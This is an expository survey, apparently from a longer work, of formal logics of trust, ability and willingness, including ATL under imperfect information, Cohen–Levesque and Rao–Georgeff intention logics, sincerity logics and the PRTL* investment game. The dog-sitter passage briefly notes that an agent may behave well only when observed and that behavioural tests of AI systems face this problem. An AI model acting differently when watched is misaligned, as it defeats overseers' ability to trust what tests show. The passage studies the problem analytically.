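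The top row contains only 0 and 1, so Robot 1 can secure "position 0 or position 1" by pushing, although it can't secure either specific position. This has the same structure as Kenny's cards, and ATL handles it for the same reason as Brown's definition does. Herzig's logic can't express this kind of ability because it defines ability as control over particular facts.

Longer tasks need a strategy that covers several states. Robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever by waiting at 0 and pushing at 2. From 0 the carriage stays or goes back to 2, and from 2 it stays or goes forward to 0. But robot 1 can't ensure that the carriage ever reaches position 1, because robot 2 might always happen to do the same as robot 1, which would keep the carriage still. Under ATL, this possibility means that robot 1 lacks the ability to bring the carriage to position 1, even if robot 2 has no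 reason to interfere.

### The two doors

ATL assumes that agents always know which state they are in. Suppose Tom is playing a game show on Mara's behalf. A prize is behind one of two doors, but he doesn't know which, and he may open only one.

If the prize is behind the left door, Tom can win by opening it, so ⟪Tom⟫X(win) is true. If the prize is behind the right door, he can win by opening that one, so the formula is true again. Since it is true in both situations Tom considers possible, "Tom knows that ⟪Tom⟫X(win)" is also true. In a straightforward combination of ATL with a logic of knowledge, then, Tom can win and knows that he can, even though he can only guess which door to open.

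The trouble comes from strategies that nobody in Tom's position could carry out. A strategy s is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two states that the agent can't tell apart. In symbols, if q ~ q′ then s(q) = s(q′), where q ~ q′ means that the agent can't distinguish state q from state q′. Tom has four strategies:

| If the prize is on the left | If the prize is on the right | Uniform? | Wins when the prize is |
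|---|---|---|---|
| open left | open left | yes | on the left |
| open right | open right | yes | on the right |
| open left | open right | no | on either side |
| open right | open left | no | on neither side |

The only strategy that wins in both situations is "open the door with the prize behind it", which isn't uniform. Goranko (2024) makes the same point with an ace and a joker, where the player can't execute the strategy "choose the Ace".

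Allowing only uniform strategies doesn't solve the problem. If the prize is on the left, "open the left door, whatever happens" is a uniform strategy that wins. Tom knows that some uniform strategy will win, but not which one. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, give the example of a robber in front of a safe whose code is 23087. He could type 23087, and he knows that some code opens the safe, but a guess has one chance in 100,000 of being right.

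Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the ones before it:

- The agent may happen to behave in a way that secures the result.
- The agent has a uniform strategy that secures the result from the actual state, whether or not it knows this.
- The agent knows that it has such a strategy.
- There is a particular uniform strategy that the agent knows will secure the result.

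Tom has every level of competence except the last. Knowing that a winning strategy exists means that for each situation he considers possible, some uniform strategy wins in it. Knowing which strategy wins means that a single uniform strategy wins in all of those situations. Philosophers call these knowledge *de dicto* and knowledge *de re*. A detective who knows that somebody is the murderer has the first kind, and one who knows who the murderer is has the second.

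The weaker levels also have odd consequences over time. Suppose Tom has to choose his strategy before the host hides the prize. No uniform strategy guarantees a win at that point, but one does once the host has hidden the prize. Tom therefore gains the second and third levels of ability even though he has done nothing and learned nothing.

He could gain the fourth by finding out where the prize is. Jamroga describes a doctor whose patient's symptoms fit two diseases, each with its own treatment. The doctor can't be sure of curing the patient straight away, but she can order a blood test and then choose the right treatment. The computer scientist Robert Moore allowed for such cases by defining "can" in terms of itself. On his definition, an agent can achieve a goal if she knows of an action that will achieve it, or of an action after which she will be able to achieve it. The doctor must also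 remember the test result when she chooses the treatment, so in this case memory is part of her competence.

A truster can sometimes supply the missing knowledge herself. If Mara knows where the prize is, she only has to tell Tom.

### From "can" and "intends to" to "will succeed"

Suppose that the prize is on the left and that Tom intends to win, but he opens the door on the right and loses. If "can" has any of the three weaker meanings, Mara was correct to believe that Tom could win and that he intended to, but she is disappointed anyway. This doesn't happen in Herzig's logic, where an agent that controls a fact and attempts to change it doesn't have to work out how.

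Under the strongest meaning of competence, the inference is almost valid. Some uniform strategy wins in every situation that Tom considers possible. The actual situation is one of these, because Tom's information is knowledge and knowledge never rules out the truth, so he wins if he follows that strategy. If he instead wrongly believed that the prize was on the right, he would be confident in a strategy that loses.

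The inference also requires the assumption that an agent who intends a result and knows a strategy for achieving it will carry that strategy through. People sometimes fail to do so. For example, Ines may know two routes that would each get Mara to the airport on time, but turn back halfway along one to try the other, making Mara miss her flight.

A group can fail even when each member is competent and willing, because the members may not settle on the same plan. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane can get past each other if both pull over to their own left or both to their own right. Each knows that both options work and intends to get past, but they may still collide because one may choose left and the other right. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that agents who can't talk beforehand should all be able to identify the same winning strategy, know that the others can, know that the others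 know this, and so on. Someone who trusts a group therefore has to ask how its members will settle on one plan.

### What the stronger sense costs

Checking an ATL formula takes little computation when agents know which state they are in. The time needed is proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. A program can work backwards from the goal, deciding what to do in one state at a time.

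This method doesn't work when an agent can't tell some states apart, because the agent must make the same choice in all of them. A program may have to consider whole strategies instead. An agent with two actions in each of thirty distinguishable situations has 1,073,741,824 uniform strategies.

Pierre-Yves Schobbens proved that checking strategic ability under ignorance is NP-hard, even with a single agent and a single goal. He did this by turning a well-known logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables so that every clause in a list comes out true. In the game, an agent goes through the clauses and declares variables true or false. States that concern the same variable look alike to the agent, so a uniform strategy has to give the variable the same value each time. The agent has a winning strategy exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The puzzle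 is NP-complete, which means that solutions are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. Checking whether the agent has a winning strategy is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

For agents without memory of past states, the full problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. Roughly, a program could solve it in polynomial time if it could call on an instant solver for NP problems. One-step goals like Tom's take little computation for one or two agents but are NP-complete for groups of three or more. If agents remember everything they have observed, the problem is undecidable with more than three agents, as *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) notes. A modeller can sometimes avoid this by writing the memory into the state, for example by adding the doctor's test result to the patient's chart.

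These results can't be compared directly with the PSPACE results for Herzig's logic. The results here give complexity relative to the number of transitions in a fully written-out model, whereas Herzig describes a model by a short list of facts that may represent exponentially many states.

In practice, researchers often use approximate checks. In *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023) modelled AI modules that gather data, train on it and pass their models to one another. They asked, for example, whether an intruder has a strategy to keep the quality of every module's model below a given level. They considered an exact check infeasible, so they used an approximation.

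The ATL check takes little computation and is still useful as a filter. An agent that couldn't guarantee the task even if it always knew which state it was in can't guarantee it with less information, so the truster can reject any trustee that fails the check. If a trustee passes, the truster still has to find out whether it would know what to do.

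## What counts as willingness

A trustee who knows exactly how to do a task may still leave it undone. Writers on trust have put at least four things under the heading of willingness. In Ines's case they would be:

- a preference: she would like Mara to catch the flight but has no plans to do anything about it;
- an intention: she has decided to drive Mara and has set an alarm;
- an attempt: she is turning the key in the ignition, which is what willingness amounts to in Herzig's minimal logic;
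- a standing disposition: she drives friends to the airport whenever they ask, though nobody has asked this week.

The choice of definition affects whom Mara can trust. At midnight Ines is asleep and attempting nothing, so she is unwilling if willingness means attempting. Mara would still do better to rely on a sleeping driver who has set an alarm than on one who is awake and undecided.

### Intention as commitment

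The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a belief combined with a desire. He described intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. Ines's plan is partial because she has settled when to leave but not where to park.

*Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 overview, lists seven requirements that the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque drew from Bratman's work. An agent who intends to do something must work out how to do it, so Ines checks that she has petrol. She must also avoid conflicting intentions, such as staying at a party until four, and be inclined to try again if her first attempt fails. Somebody who merely wished Mara well might do none of this. The agent must believe that success is possible, must not believe that she will fail, and in suitable circumstances must believe that she will succeed. She need not intend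 every side effect she expects.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define intention in two stages. An agent's goals are whatever holds in all the futures she has chosen. She has a *persistent* goal φ when:

- φ is one of her goals for the future, and she believes that φ is not yet true;
- she will not drop the goal until she believes either that φ is true or that it never will be.

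Ines intends an action when she has the persistent goal of having done it right after believing she was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If she drove to the airport in her sleep, she would not have carried out an intention to drive there.

A trustee with such a goal can be too stubborn. Suppose Ines hears at four in the morning that the airline has cancelled Mara's flight. She can still drive to the airport, so she isn't allowed to drop the goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, compare several policies for keeping intentions (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). A *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it. A *single-minded* agent also gives it up if she stops believing that it is possible. An *open-minded* agent gives it up once it is no longer among her goals. Only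 an open-minded Ines can stay in bed after the cancellation, but the same policy lets her stay in bed if she stops caring whether Mara flies.

Mara would want something in between, which Cohen and Levesque's theory allows. In it, an agent can hold an intention relative to another belief, including a belief about what someone else intends. If Ines's intention is relative to her belief that Mara still intends to fly, Ines may drop it when Mara gives up on the trip, but not because the bed is warm.

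Commitment also does not guarantee success. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that she has succeeded. They assume that nobody keeps an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent gives hers up only when she believes she has achieved it. They point out that the proof never uses the link between intention and action. Ines would satisfy the theorem if she dreamed that she had driven Mara to the airport and woke up convinced. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, Rao and Georgeff also have to assume that her beliefs are true, a condition they admit is hard for real agents to meet.

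### The dentist

A patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and be certain that it will hurt, without intending to be in pain. Many logics of intention have trouble representing this distinction because they treat goals like beliefs, as whatever holds throughout a set of possible situations. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) also call this the package deal problem in lecture notes on practical reasoning.

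The trouble starts from a reasonable assumption in Cohen and Levesque's logic, which is that an agent chooses only among futures she considers possible. Anything she believes therefore holds in all her chosen futures too, and so is one of her goals. Write f for "the dentist fills the tooth" and p for "the patient is in pain":

1. The patient has the goal f.
2. She believes f → p.
3. So f → p is also one of her goals.
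4. In every future she has chosen, both f and f → p hold, so p holds as well. Pain is one of her goals.

Cohen and Levesque accept that pain is one of the patient's goals in this thin sense but deny that she intends it. The goal is not persistent, because she would drop it if she learned of a painless method, even though she had neither achieved it nor found it impossible. This works for a patient who might stop believing that fillings hurt. If she believes it until the end, her goal of being in pain lasts as long as her goal of having the filling, and the difference between them disappears.

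Rao and Georgeff want pain not to count as the patient's goal, however firmly she believes that the filling will hurt. In their logic, each situation she believes possible must contain a future she has chosen, but she may also choose futures that lie in none of these situations. In one of these extra futures the dentist fills the tooth painlessly, so pain doesn't occur in all her chosen futures and is not a goal. This is the right answer, but it depends on letting her choose a future that she has ruled out. She also still intends every truth of logic, including that it will either rain or not rain on the day of the filling.

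Side effects matter to trust because people rely on them. Suppose Ines's old diesel car wakes the man downstairs every working day, and he has stopped setting an alarm. Ines knows that her car wakes him, but she doesn't intend it to. If she did, she would look for another way to wake him once she bought an electric car. Instead, she will drive off quietly and he will be late for work. A logic that counted expected side effects as intended would wrongly classify her as willing to wake him, and he would discover the error only when she changed cars.

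### Choosing to act now

Before Herzig designed his minimal logic, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *A logic of trust and reputation* (2010), had turned Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition into a richer logic of time, action, belief and choice. Bourdon and colleagues write its definition of trust as a goal of the truster together with a belief about three conditions:

Trust(i, j:a, φ) = Goal(i, φ) ∧ Bᵢ(CExt(j:a) ∧ CInt(j:a) ∧ Res(j:a, φ))

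Here j:a means that agent j performs action a. The parts are:

- Goal(i, φ): in every future that i chooses, φ is true sooner or later.
- CExt(j:a), the external condition: j can perform a.
- CInt(j:a), the internal condition: j chooses that j performs a now.
- Res(j:a, φ), the result: φ is true after every possible performance of a by j.

Willingness, the internal condition, keeps the choice from Cohen and Levesque's theory but leaves out the commitment, which an agent hardly needs if she is about to act. Herzig and colleagues insist on "now" because, as Nygren reports, a trustee who only had to act eventually could put the task off forever. For example, Ines might sincerely choose, every day, to drive Mara tomorrow.

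The logic also lets a patient choose to have a filling without choosing the pain she expects. It requires only that at least one of her chosen futures be among those she believes possible, so the others may be painless. But the filling hurts in the one she believes possible, so she can't have a painless visit as a chosen goal either. That seems right for somebody who has decided to go, even if she would love to avoid the pain.

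The logic links choice to action very tightly. One of its axioms is that an agent who can do something and chooses to do it does it. Another is that whatever an agent does, it chose to do. Nygren sets out the theorem that follows:

j can perform a and intends to perform a, if and only if j performs a.

This lets a truster infer willingness from behaviour. If Ines could have driven and didn't, she did not intend to. It rules out weakness of will, in which someone who is able to get up decides to and then doesn't. It also rules out accidents, because a guest who knocks over a vase counts as having chosen to. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, by contrast, agents can do things they don't intend, and an agent that acts on an intention may try and fail.

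### Trust now and trust on condition

At midnight Mara can't yet trust Ines in the sense just defined, since Ines is not choosing to drive now. Nor can she trust her in a week when she has no flight to catch, because she lacks the goal. Yet people do say that they trust a friend to help if they ever need it. Herzig and colleagues therefore distinguish *occurrent* trust, which concerns an action here and now, from *dispositional* trust, which concerns what the trustee would do in some circumstance k. Agent i has dispositional trust in j when:

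- i considers it possible that, now or at some later time, k will hold and i will have the goal φ;
- i believes that, now and always, if k holds and i has the goal φ, then j can perform a, j intends to perform a, and φ will result.

Let k be "Mara asked the evening before". Mara is sure Ines will drive her whenever she needs a lift and has asked, but has no idea what Ines will do otherwise. One Saturday Ines is away, and a stranger in Mara's building offers her a seat because he is leaving for the same flight. She believes he is able to drive her and is about to leave, but doubts he would drive her on request. The table shows the situation at half past four on four mornings.

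| Morning and driver | Mara wants to get to the airport | She asked the evening before | Trust now | Trust on condition k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Ines | no | no | no | yes |
| Wednesday, Ines | yes | no | no | yes |
| Friday, Ines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Saturday, the stranger | yes | no | yes | no |

On Friday, Mara's present trust follows from her conditional trust. She wants to get to the airport, knows that she wants to, and believes that she asked. Since she believes that Ines is able and willing whenever these things hold, she believes that Ines is able and willing now. On Wednesday she doesn't believe that she asked, so she can't draw this conclusion. On Saturday she has present trust in the stranger but not conditional trust, so she would be unwise to rely on the stranger for her next trip.

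The content of conditional trust depends almost entirely on the condition k. If k is "the driver is taking Mara to the airport", then every driver is willing to take her on that condition, because in this logic anyone who does something is able to do it and intends to. An assurance that somebody is willing "in the right circumstances" is therefore uninformative until the speaker specifies the circumstances.

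In their *Prolegomena*, which uses a preliminary version of the logic, Herzig and colleagues list several reasons why a seller may be willing to send a product. He may do it because he believes that the customer wants it, because she has paid, out of obedience to a norm, out of fear of punishment, or out of pure altruism. They write the first reason as a condition on the trustee's beliefs, "j believes that i wants j to perform a", and say that a trustee who intends the action on this condition is willing to do it *for i*. An obedient trustee intends the action when he believes that he is obliged to do it. Both kinds of willingness depend on the trustee's beliefs, so a misunderstanding can prevent them. If Ines wrongly thinks that Mara has decided to take the bus, Ines will stay in bed, however devoted she is.

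The preliminary version set separate conditions for ability, power and willingness, and Herzig and colleagues noticed that these conditions might never all hold at once. For example, Ines might be able to drive only at weekends, when her sister lends her the car, but willing only on weekdays. Under that version, Mara would still have conditional trust in her. The 2010 definition prevents this by using one condition for all three and requiring Mara to consider it possible that the condition will hold when she needs the lift.

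### Information sources

When the task is to provide information, competence and willingness take a special form. The logician Robert Demolombe analysed trust in a source into separate properties, two of which do most of the work:

- i trusts j's *sincerity* about φ when i knows that if j tells i that φ, then j believes φ.
- i trusts j's *competence* about φ when i knows that if j believes φ, then φ is true.

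If j is both sincere and competent, i can infer the facts from what j says. Suppose Ines tells Mara that the motorway is open. If Ines is sincere, she believes that it is open, and if she is also competent about traffic, it is open. She may mislead Mara by mistake if she is sincere but relying on yesterday's traffic report, or she may be insincere and mislead Mara despite having perfect information. Asking Ines where she heard it would help Mara guard against outdated information but not against insincerity.

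Sincerity is a weak form of willingness, though. If Ines knows that the motorway is closed and says nothing, she still meets the condition because she hasn't lied. Mara also needs her to be forthcoming, meaning that if Ines believes the motorway is closed, she will say so. Another problem is that Demolombe defines trust through knowledge instead of belief, so nobody can trust a liar's sincerity about the thing he is lying about, yet most people who fall for a lie would say that they did.

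Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, replace knowledge with belief. They introduce an operator, written here Sᵢⱼφ, for "i trusts that j is sincere about φ", and apply it to things that j has already told i. Its central axiom is:

Sᵢⱼφ → BᵢBⱼφ

If Mara trusts that Ines is sincere about the motorway being open, Mara believes that Ines believes it, but she need not believe it herself. So she can trust the sincerity of two friends who contradict each other, since one of them may be mistaken. But she can't trust one friend's sincerity about both a statement and its denial.

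Leturc and Bonnet contrast this with Churn-Jung Liau's earlier logic of trust in a source's judgement, where nearly the reverse holds. In Liau's logic, if Mara trusts Ines's judgement about φ and believes that Ines has told her φ, she believes φ. So in the basic version, she can't accept contradictory reports from two sources whose judgement she trusts. But she can trust one source's judgement about both φ and its denial, as she needs to when she asks a question without yet knowing the answer. *Inferring Trust*, by Dastani, Herzig and colleagues, adds topics to Liau's logic, so that trust in a source about one statement can extend to other statements on the same topic.

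Trust in sincerity doesn't pass along a chain. Suppose Ines tells Mara that she trusts Tom's sincerity about the motorway being open. If Mara trusts Ines's sincerity about this, Leturc and Bonnet can prove that Mara believes that Ines believes that Tom believes that the motorway is open. They can't conclude that Mara trusts Tom, because Ines may be sincere but wrong about him.

The side-effect problem has a counterpart here. If Mara trusts Ines's sincerity about two statements, the logic requires that she also trust Ines's sincerity about everything that follows from them. In Leturc and Bonnet's example, a source reports that a company's finances are excellent, which implies that the company is worth investing in. They argue that artificial agents can be assumed rational, so an agent that believes the premises will believe the conclusion. Even if that is so, the source never recommended investing,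 and it is odd to call it sincere about something it hasn't said.

Leturc and Bonnet's logic also has no operators for time, which causes difficulty when someone changes her mind. Ines says at ten in the evening that she will drive Mara, and at midnight she says that she won't. She may have meant it both times, but Mara can't trust her sincerity on both occasions unless a modeller includes the hour in each statement.

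### Threats, second thoughts and cameras

Three hard cases show how much the definitions of willingness differ. The first trustee is a driver whose boss has threatened to sack her unless she takes Mara to the airport. It is five o'clock and she is driving Mara there. The second is a driver who intends at midnight to take Mara at five, but will stay in bed if it rains. The third is a dog-sitter who walks Mara's dog only when the hall camera is on. It is on now, and he is walking the dog.

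| Willingness as | Threatened driver | Driver who dislikes rain | Dog-sitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| attempting now (Herzig's minimal logic) | willing | not yet willing | willing |
| choosing to act now (the 2010 logic) | willing | not yet willing | willing |
| having a persistent goal (Cohen and Levesque) | willing if the threat lasts until she arrives | willing if it stays dry | willing if the camera stays on until he finishes |
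| single-minded commitment (Rao and Georgeff) | unwilling if the boss might relent on the way | unwilling if it might rain | unwilling if the camera might fail during the walk |
| acting whenever the trustee believes Mara wants it (willing for Mara) | willing only if there is a threat every time | willing only if it is dry every time | willing only if the camera is on every time |

Many people would say that the threatened driver is acting against her will. The logics of attempt and present choice can't express this, because she chooses what she does, given the threat. That may be good enough for Mara on the day. Herzig and colleagues count fear of punishment among the conditions for willingness, so they too would call the driver willing as long as the threat stands. But if the driver changes jobs and the threat no longer applies, Mara should not expect a lift from her next month.

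The example of the driver who dislikes rain shows that the logics treat time differently. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each possible situation is a single line of events, so whether a goal persists depends on what actually happens. If the night is dry, the driver keeps her goal, and she has the same persistent goal as a colleague who would have come through a blizzard. Rao and Georgeff use branching futures and require the intention to last on all of them, which distinguishes the two drivers at midnight, before anyone knows the weather. But hardly anyone meets this requirement, because almost everyone has some possible future in which they would go back to sleep.

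For tasks with several steps, Bourdon and colleagues are as strict about willingness as they are about executability. The agent must be willing to take the first step and, however it turns out, the second. If an argument over borrowing her sister's car might put Ines off, she counts from the start as unwilling to do the whole task. A truster could reasonably prefer a looser definition that tolerates unlikely changes of mind, but that requires probabilities.

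The dog-sitter is the hardest to detect. If the camera never fails, he walks the dog every time Mara wants him to, so he is willing for her by the definition in the last row. He counts as willing in the 2010 logic for the same reason that the driver passes on a dry night in Cohen and Levesque's logic, which is that "always" covers only what actually happens. But to trust him, Mara must believe that he is willing, and that belief must hold in every situation she considers possible. If she suspects that the camera might fail and that he would then stay on the sofa, she doesn't have conditional trust in him. More recordings of him walking the dog won't resolve her doubt, because a devoted sitter would produce the same recordings. Behavioural tests of AI systems have the same problem.

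## Measuring trust in ability and trust in willingness by probability

Nearly no one counts as willing if the definition requires an intention to last in every possible future. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, replaced such yes-or-no conditions with probabilities. Their logic, PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), measures trust in an agent's ability and trust in its willingness separately. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) published a fuller version under the same title, in which agents can also reason about one another's trust.

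Huang and Kwiatkowska wanted to help people decide how far to rely on machines such as self-driving cars. They mention a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, which they attribute to the driver trusting the car too much, but their running example is a game about money.

### The investment game

Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. Alice can keep her money or invest it with Bob, who can turn the combined 15 dollars into 40. Bob then either shares the 40 dollars equally or keeps it all.

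| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice 0, Bob 40 |
| Alice withholds | Alice 10, Bob 5 | Alice 10, Bob 5 |

If Bob cares only about money, he will keep the 40 dollars, so Alice should withhold. In experiments, however, most people in Alice's position invest. The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers suggested changing Bob's payoffs to include the value of being trusted, adding 5 if he shares and subtracting 20 if he keeps the money. Bob then gets 25 for sharing and 20 for keeping, so he should share and Alice should invest. Huang and colleagues keep the original payoffs and add the players' states of mind to the model.

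The model is a stochastic game. It works like an ATL model, except that each combination of actions determines the probability of each next state rather than a single next state.

### Goals and intentions as hidden parts of the state

Each state records what Alice and Bob have done so far and their goals and intentions. Alice is either active or passive. Bob is either an investor, who wants long-term profits, or an opportunist, who wants a quick gain. An agent can have several goals at once, even inconsistent ones, but only one intention, which comes with a rule for acting. Alice invests with probability 0.9 if she is active and 0.3 if she is passive. Bob intends either to share or to keep, and he does what he intends.

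Alice and Bob see each other's actions but not each other's goals or intentions.

PRTL* distinguishes two sets of intentions that Bob has at any point in the game:

- His *permitted* intentions are those the model allows him to adopt, whether or not he ever would. Sharing and keeping are both permitted.
- His *possible* intentions are those he might actually adopt, given everything that has happened. They must all be permitted.

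A modeller can also use the permitted set to impose rules on an agent. An agent that could easily do something but isn't allowed to may then count as unable to do it.

If Bob is an opportunist, he always keeps the money. If he is an investor, he shares it when he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active, because he hopes that earning her trust will pay off later. Otherwise he keeps it. So when he decides, he has exactly one possible intention, although Alice may not know which.

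### Beliefs from prior expectations

Every agent starts with expectations, which Huang and colleagues call preference functions, about the other agents' goals and intentions. These expectations may come from experience or social norms, and an agent with no information can treat all the alternatives as equally likely. The agent updates them by Bayes' rule as it observes what the others do.

Bob starts out thinking that Alice is active with probability 2/3. When she invests, his belief becomes:

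P(active, given that she invests) = (2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7

This is about 0.86, above Bob's threshold of 0.7, whereas his initial 2/3 was below it. So if Bob is an investor, Alice's investment persuades him to share.

Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist, and she learns nothing new about him by investing. She believes that an investor would share with probability 3/4 and that an opportunist would never share.

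Alice and Bob can assign different probabilities to the same outcome because their expectations differ. Before Alice moves, the probability that both will end up with 20 dollars is 27/80, or about a third, for Alice if she is active, and 7/10 for Bob if he is an investor.

### Competence trust and disposition trust

Alice has now invested and wonders whether Bob will share. Her *competence trust* in him is the chance of success she should expect if he adopts his best permitted intention. Her *disposition trust* is the chance she should expect if he adopts the worst intention he might actually form.

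In symbols, let A be the truster, B the trustee and φ the task. A history h is a full record of what has happened, including the hidden goals and intentions, and Bel(h) is the probability that A gives to it. Pr(φ | h, x) is the chance of success if B adopts intention x after h. Then:

- competence trust = Σ Bel(h) × max Pr(φ | h, x), where x ranges over B's permitted intentions;
- disposition trust = Σ Bel(h) × min Pr(φ | h, x), where x ranges over B's possible intentions.

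Both sums run over all the histories that A can't tell apart from the real one. These formulas assume that an agent's state of mind determines how it acts. Huang and colleagues also define a version that drops this assumption and replaces the chance of success with the highest chance the truster can guarantee whatever the other agents do.

Alice considers two histories, one for each kind of Bob. The last column gives her plain belief that he will share, which is based on her own expectations about his intention.

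| Bob is | Alice's probability | Best permitted intention | Worst possible intention | Alice's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an investor | 1/2 | share: 1 | share: 1 | 3/4 |
| an opportunist | 1/2 | share: 1 | keep: 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | competence trust 1 | disposition trust 1/2 | belief 3/8 |

Competence trust is 1 because either kind of Bob could share if he chose to. Disposition trust is 1/2 because only the investor will. (Huang and colleagues accidentally swap the investor and the opportunist in this step, but the total is the same because Alice thinks both equally likely.) Alice's belief is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8.

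Disposition trust and belief differ because only disposition trust uses Bob's actual rule, which makes an investor certain to share once Alice has invested. Alice doesn't know the rule and allows a 1/4 chance that an investor will keep the money. This lowers her belief by 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

The difference could affect whether she invests. If she withholds, she keeps 10 dollars for certain. If she went by her belief of 3/8, she would expect 7.50 dollars from investing, so she should withhold. If she went by her disposition trust of 1/2, she would expect 10 dollars from investing, the same as from withholding. If she went by her competence trust, she should invest, so it is misleading to ask only whether a trustee is able.

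Trust also changes with experience. Suppose Alice invests and Bob keeps the money. She expects an investor to keep it with probability 1/4 and an opportunist with probability 1, so her probability that Bob is an investor falls from 1/2 to 1/5. If he shares the money instead, she becomes certain that he is an investor.

PRTL* swaps the maximum and the minimum in formulas about trust of *at most* some amount, so these formulas need careful reading. "Alice's competence trust in Bob to share is at least 1" is true, since Bob can make sure that he shares. "Alice's competence trust in Bob to share is at most 0" is also true, since he can make sure that he doesn't. The two formulas are consistent if competence trust means trust in Bob's ability to raise or lower the probability to a given level, but they would confuse a user who expects a single score.

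Competence trust also helps to define dependence. In Huang and Kwiatkowska's version, Alice strongly depends on Bob when her disposition trust reaches the required level but her plain belief does not. If she requires 0.9, she doesn't depend on him, because her disposition trust is only 1/2. Huang and colleagues replace disposition trust with competence trust in the definition, so that she does depend on him. This is an improvement, because people often depend on someone who doesn't want to help them.

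### A willing trustee with a low score

Disposition trust can never be higher than competence trust when both are about a probability of *at least* some amount. Every possible intention is also permitted, so the worst of the possible intentions can't do better than the best of the permitted ones. This holds in each history, so it also holds in the weighted total.

Disposition trust may therefore be low for reasons unrelated to willingness. Suppose Tom has had a few driving lessons and will certainly try to take Mara to the airport, but has only a 0.5 chance of getting her there. Ines would get her there with probability 0.9 if she drove, but Mara thinks Ines is equally likely to be determined to drive or determined to stay in bed.

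| | Competence trust | Disposition trust | Disposition ÷ competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ines | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Mara has nearly the same disposition trust in Tom and Ines, although Tom is entirely willing and Ines may not be willing at all. Dividing disposition trust by competence trust separates the two cases. Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply ability by willingness. A truster who did this using disposition trust as the measure of willingness would count ability twice, and would put Tom's chance of success at 0.25 when it is really 0.5.

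Ignorance can lower disposition trust too. In the game show, Tom has to guess which of two doors hides the prize. Suppose Mara doesn't know where it is either. In each of the two histories she considers, one of Tom's permitted intentions wins, so her competence trust in him is 1. But he might pick either door, and in each history one choice loses, so her disposition trust is 0. Tom badly wants to win and has an even chance, yet under PRTL* he counts as perfectly competent and completely unwilling, because the best intention used for competence trust can vary with facts that he can't see.

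Another difficulty is that disposition trust gives an unlikely intention as much weight as a likely one. Suppose an excellent driver stays in bed one morning in a thousand. Mara's disposition trust in her depends on how the modeller explains this, even though the driver's behaviour is the same either way. If the modeller treats it as a change of mind that might happen on any morning, staying in bed is always one of the driver's possible intentions, and Mara's disposition trust is 0. If the modeller attributes it to a headache that the driver either has or doesn't have, and Mara gives the headache a probability of 1/1000, her disposition trust is 0.999.

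Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give an agent only one possible intention at a time, or very few. The advice is sound, because it moves uncertainty about the trustee out of the minimum over possible intentions and into the truster's beliefs, where it is weighted by probability. Their stated reason is that disposition trust would otherwise equal competence trust whenever every permitted intention is possible, but their definitions don't support this. If Bob might either share or keep, whatever his goals, Alice's competence trust is 1 and her disposition trust is 0.

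### Letting the truster use the trustee's real rule

Alice's disposition trust depends on which intentions Bob might really form, but she can't observe his intentions. Huang and colleagues themselves concede that this may be unrealistic. They reduce the problem slightly by using only the list of Bob's possible intentions, not the probability of each, but this makes no difference when the list has one item.

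Alice's disposition trust in Bob can change even if nothing in her own mind does. Suppose Bob had initially thought that Alice was active with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. Her investment would then raise his belief only to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which is below his threshold, so he would keep the money even as an investor. Alice's disposition trust in him would be 0 instead of 1/2, even though her belief that he will share would stay at 3/8 and she may have no idea what he thinks of her.

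Huang and colleagues also describe an alternative that uses Alice's own expectations about Bob's intentions, weighted by their probabilities. In the game this gives 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8, the same as her belief. They keep the original definition for now because the alternative gets complicated when one agent reasons about another's trust. To work out how much Alice trusts him, Bob would need expectations about her expectations.

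The alternative is closer to the usual idea of trust as an attitude of the truster. It would also give Mara 0.5 in the game show if she thought Tom equally likely to pick either door, and 0.999 for the driver in both models. The original definition combines Alice's uncertainty about Bob's goals with the truth about how those goals lead him to act. It is more useful as a standard of comparison, since the gap between 3/8 and 1/2 measures how much Alice underestimates Bob because she misjudges investors.

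Huang and Kwiatkowska suggest a different test for overtrust. Suppose an agency has rated Bob on his investment record. A program can check whether Alice's trust in him as an investor is higher than the rating. The check detects overtrust only if the agency is right about Bob.

### What a program can check

PRTL* can express questions about how trust develops, such as whether Alice will almost certainly come to trust Bob to a given degree. It can also express that Bob believes, with probability at least 0.7, that Alice's disposition trust in him is at least 0.5, which might lead him to share the money.

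To answer such questions, a program would first work out each agent's possible intentions from rules like Bob's threshold, then update the agents' expectations about one another, and finally check the formula. Huang and colleagues prove that no program can do the first or last step in every case. Checking the formula is undecidable even if it concerns only one agent's beliefs and no agent has rules like Bob's.

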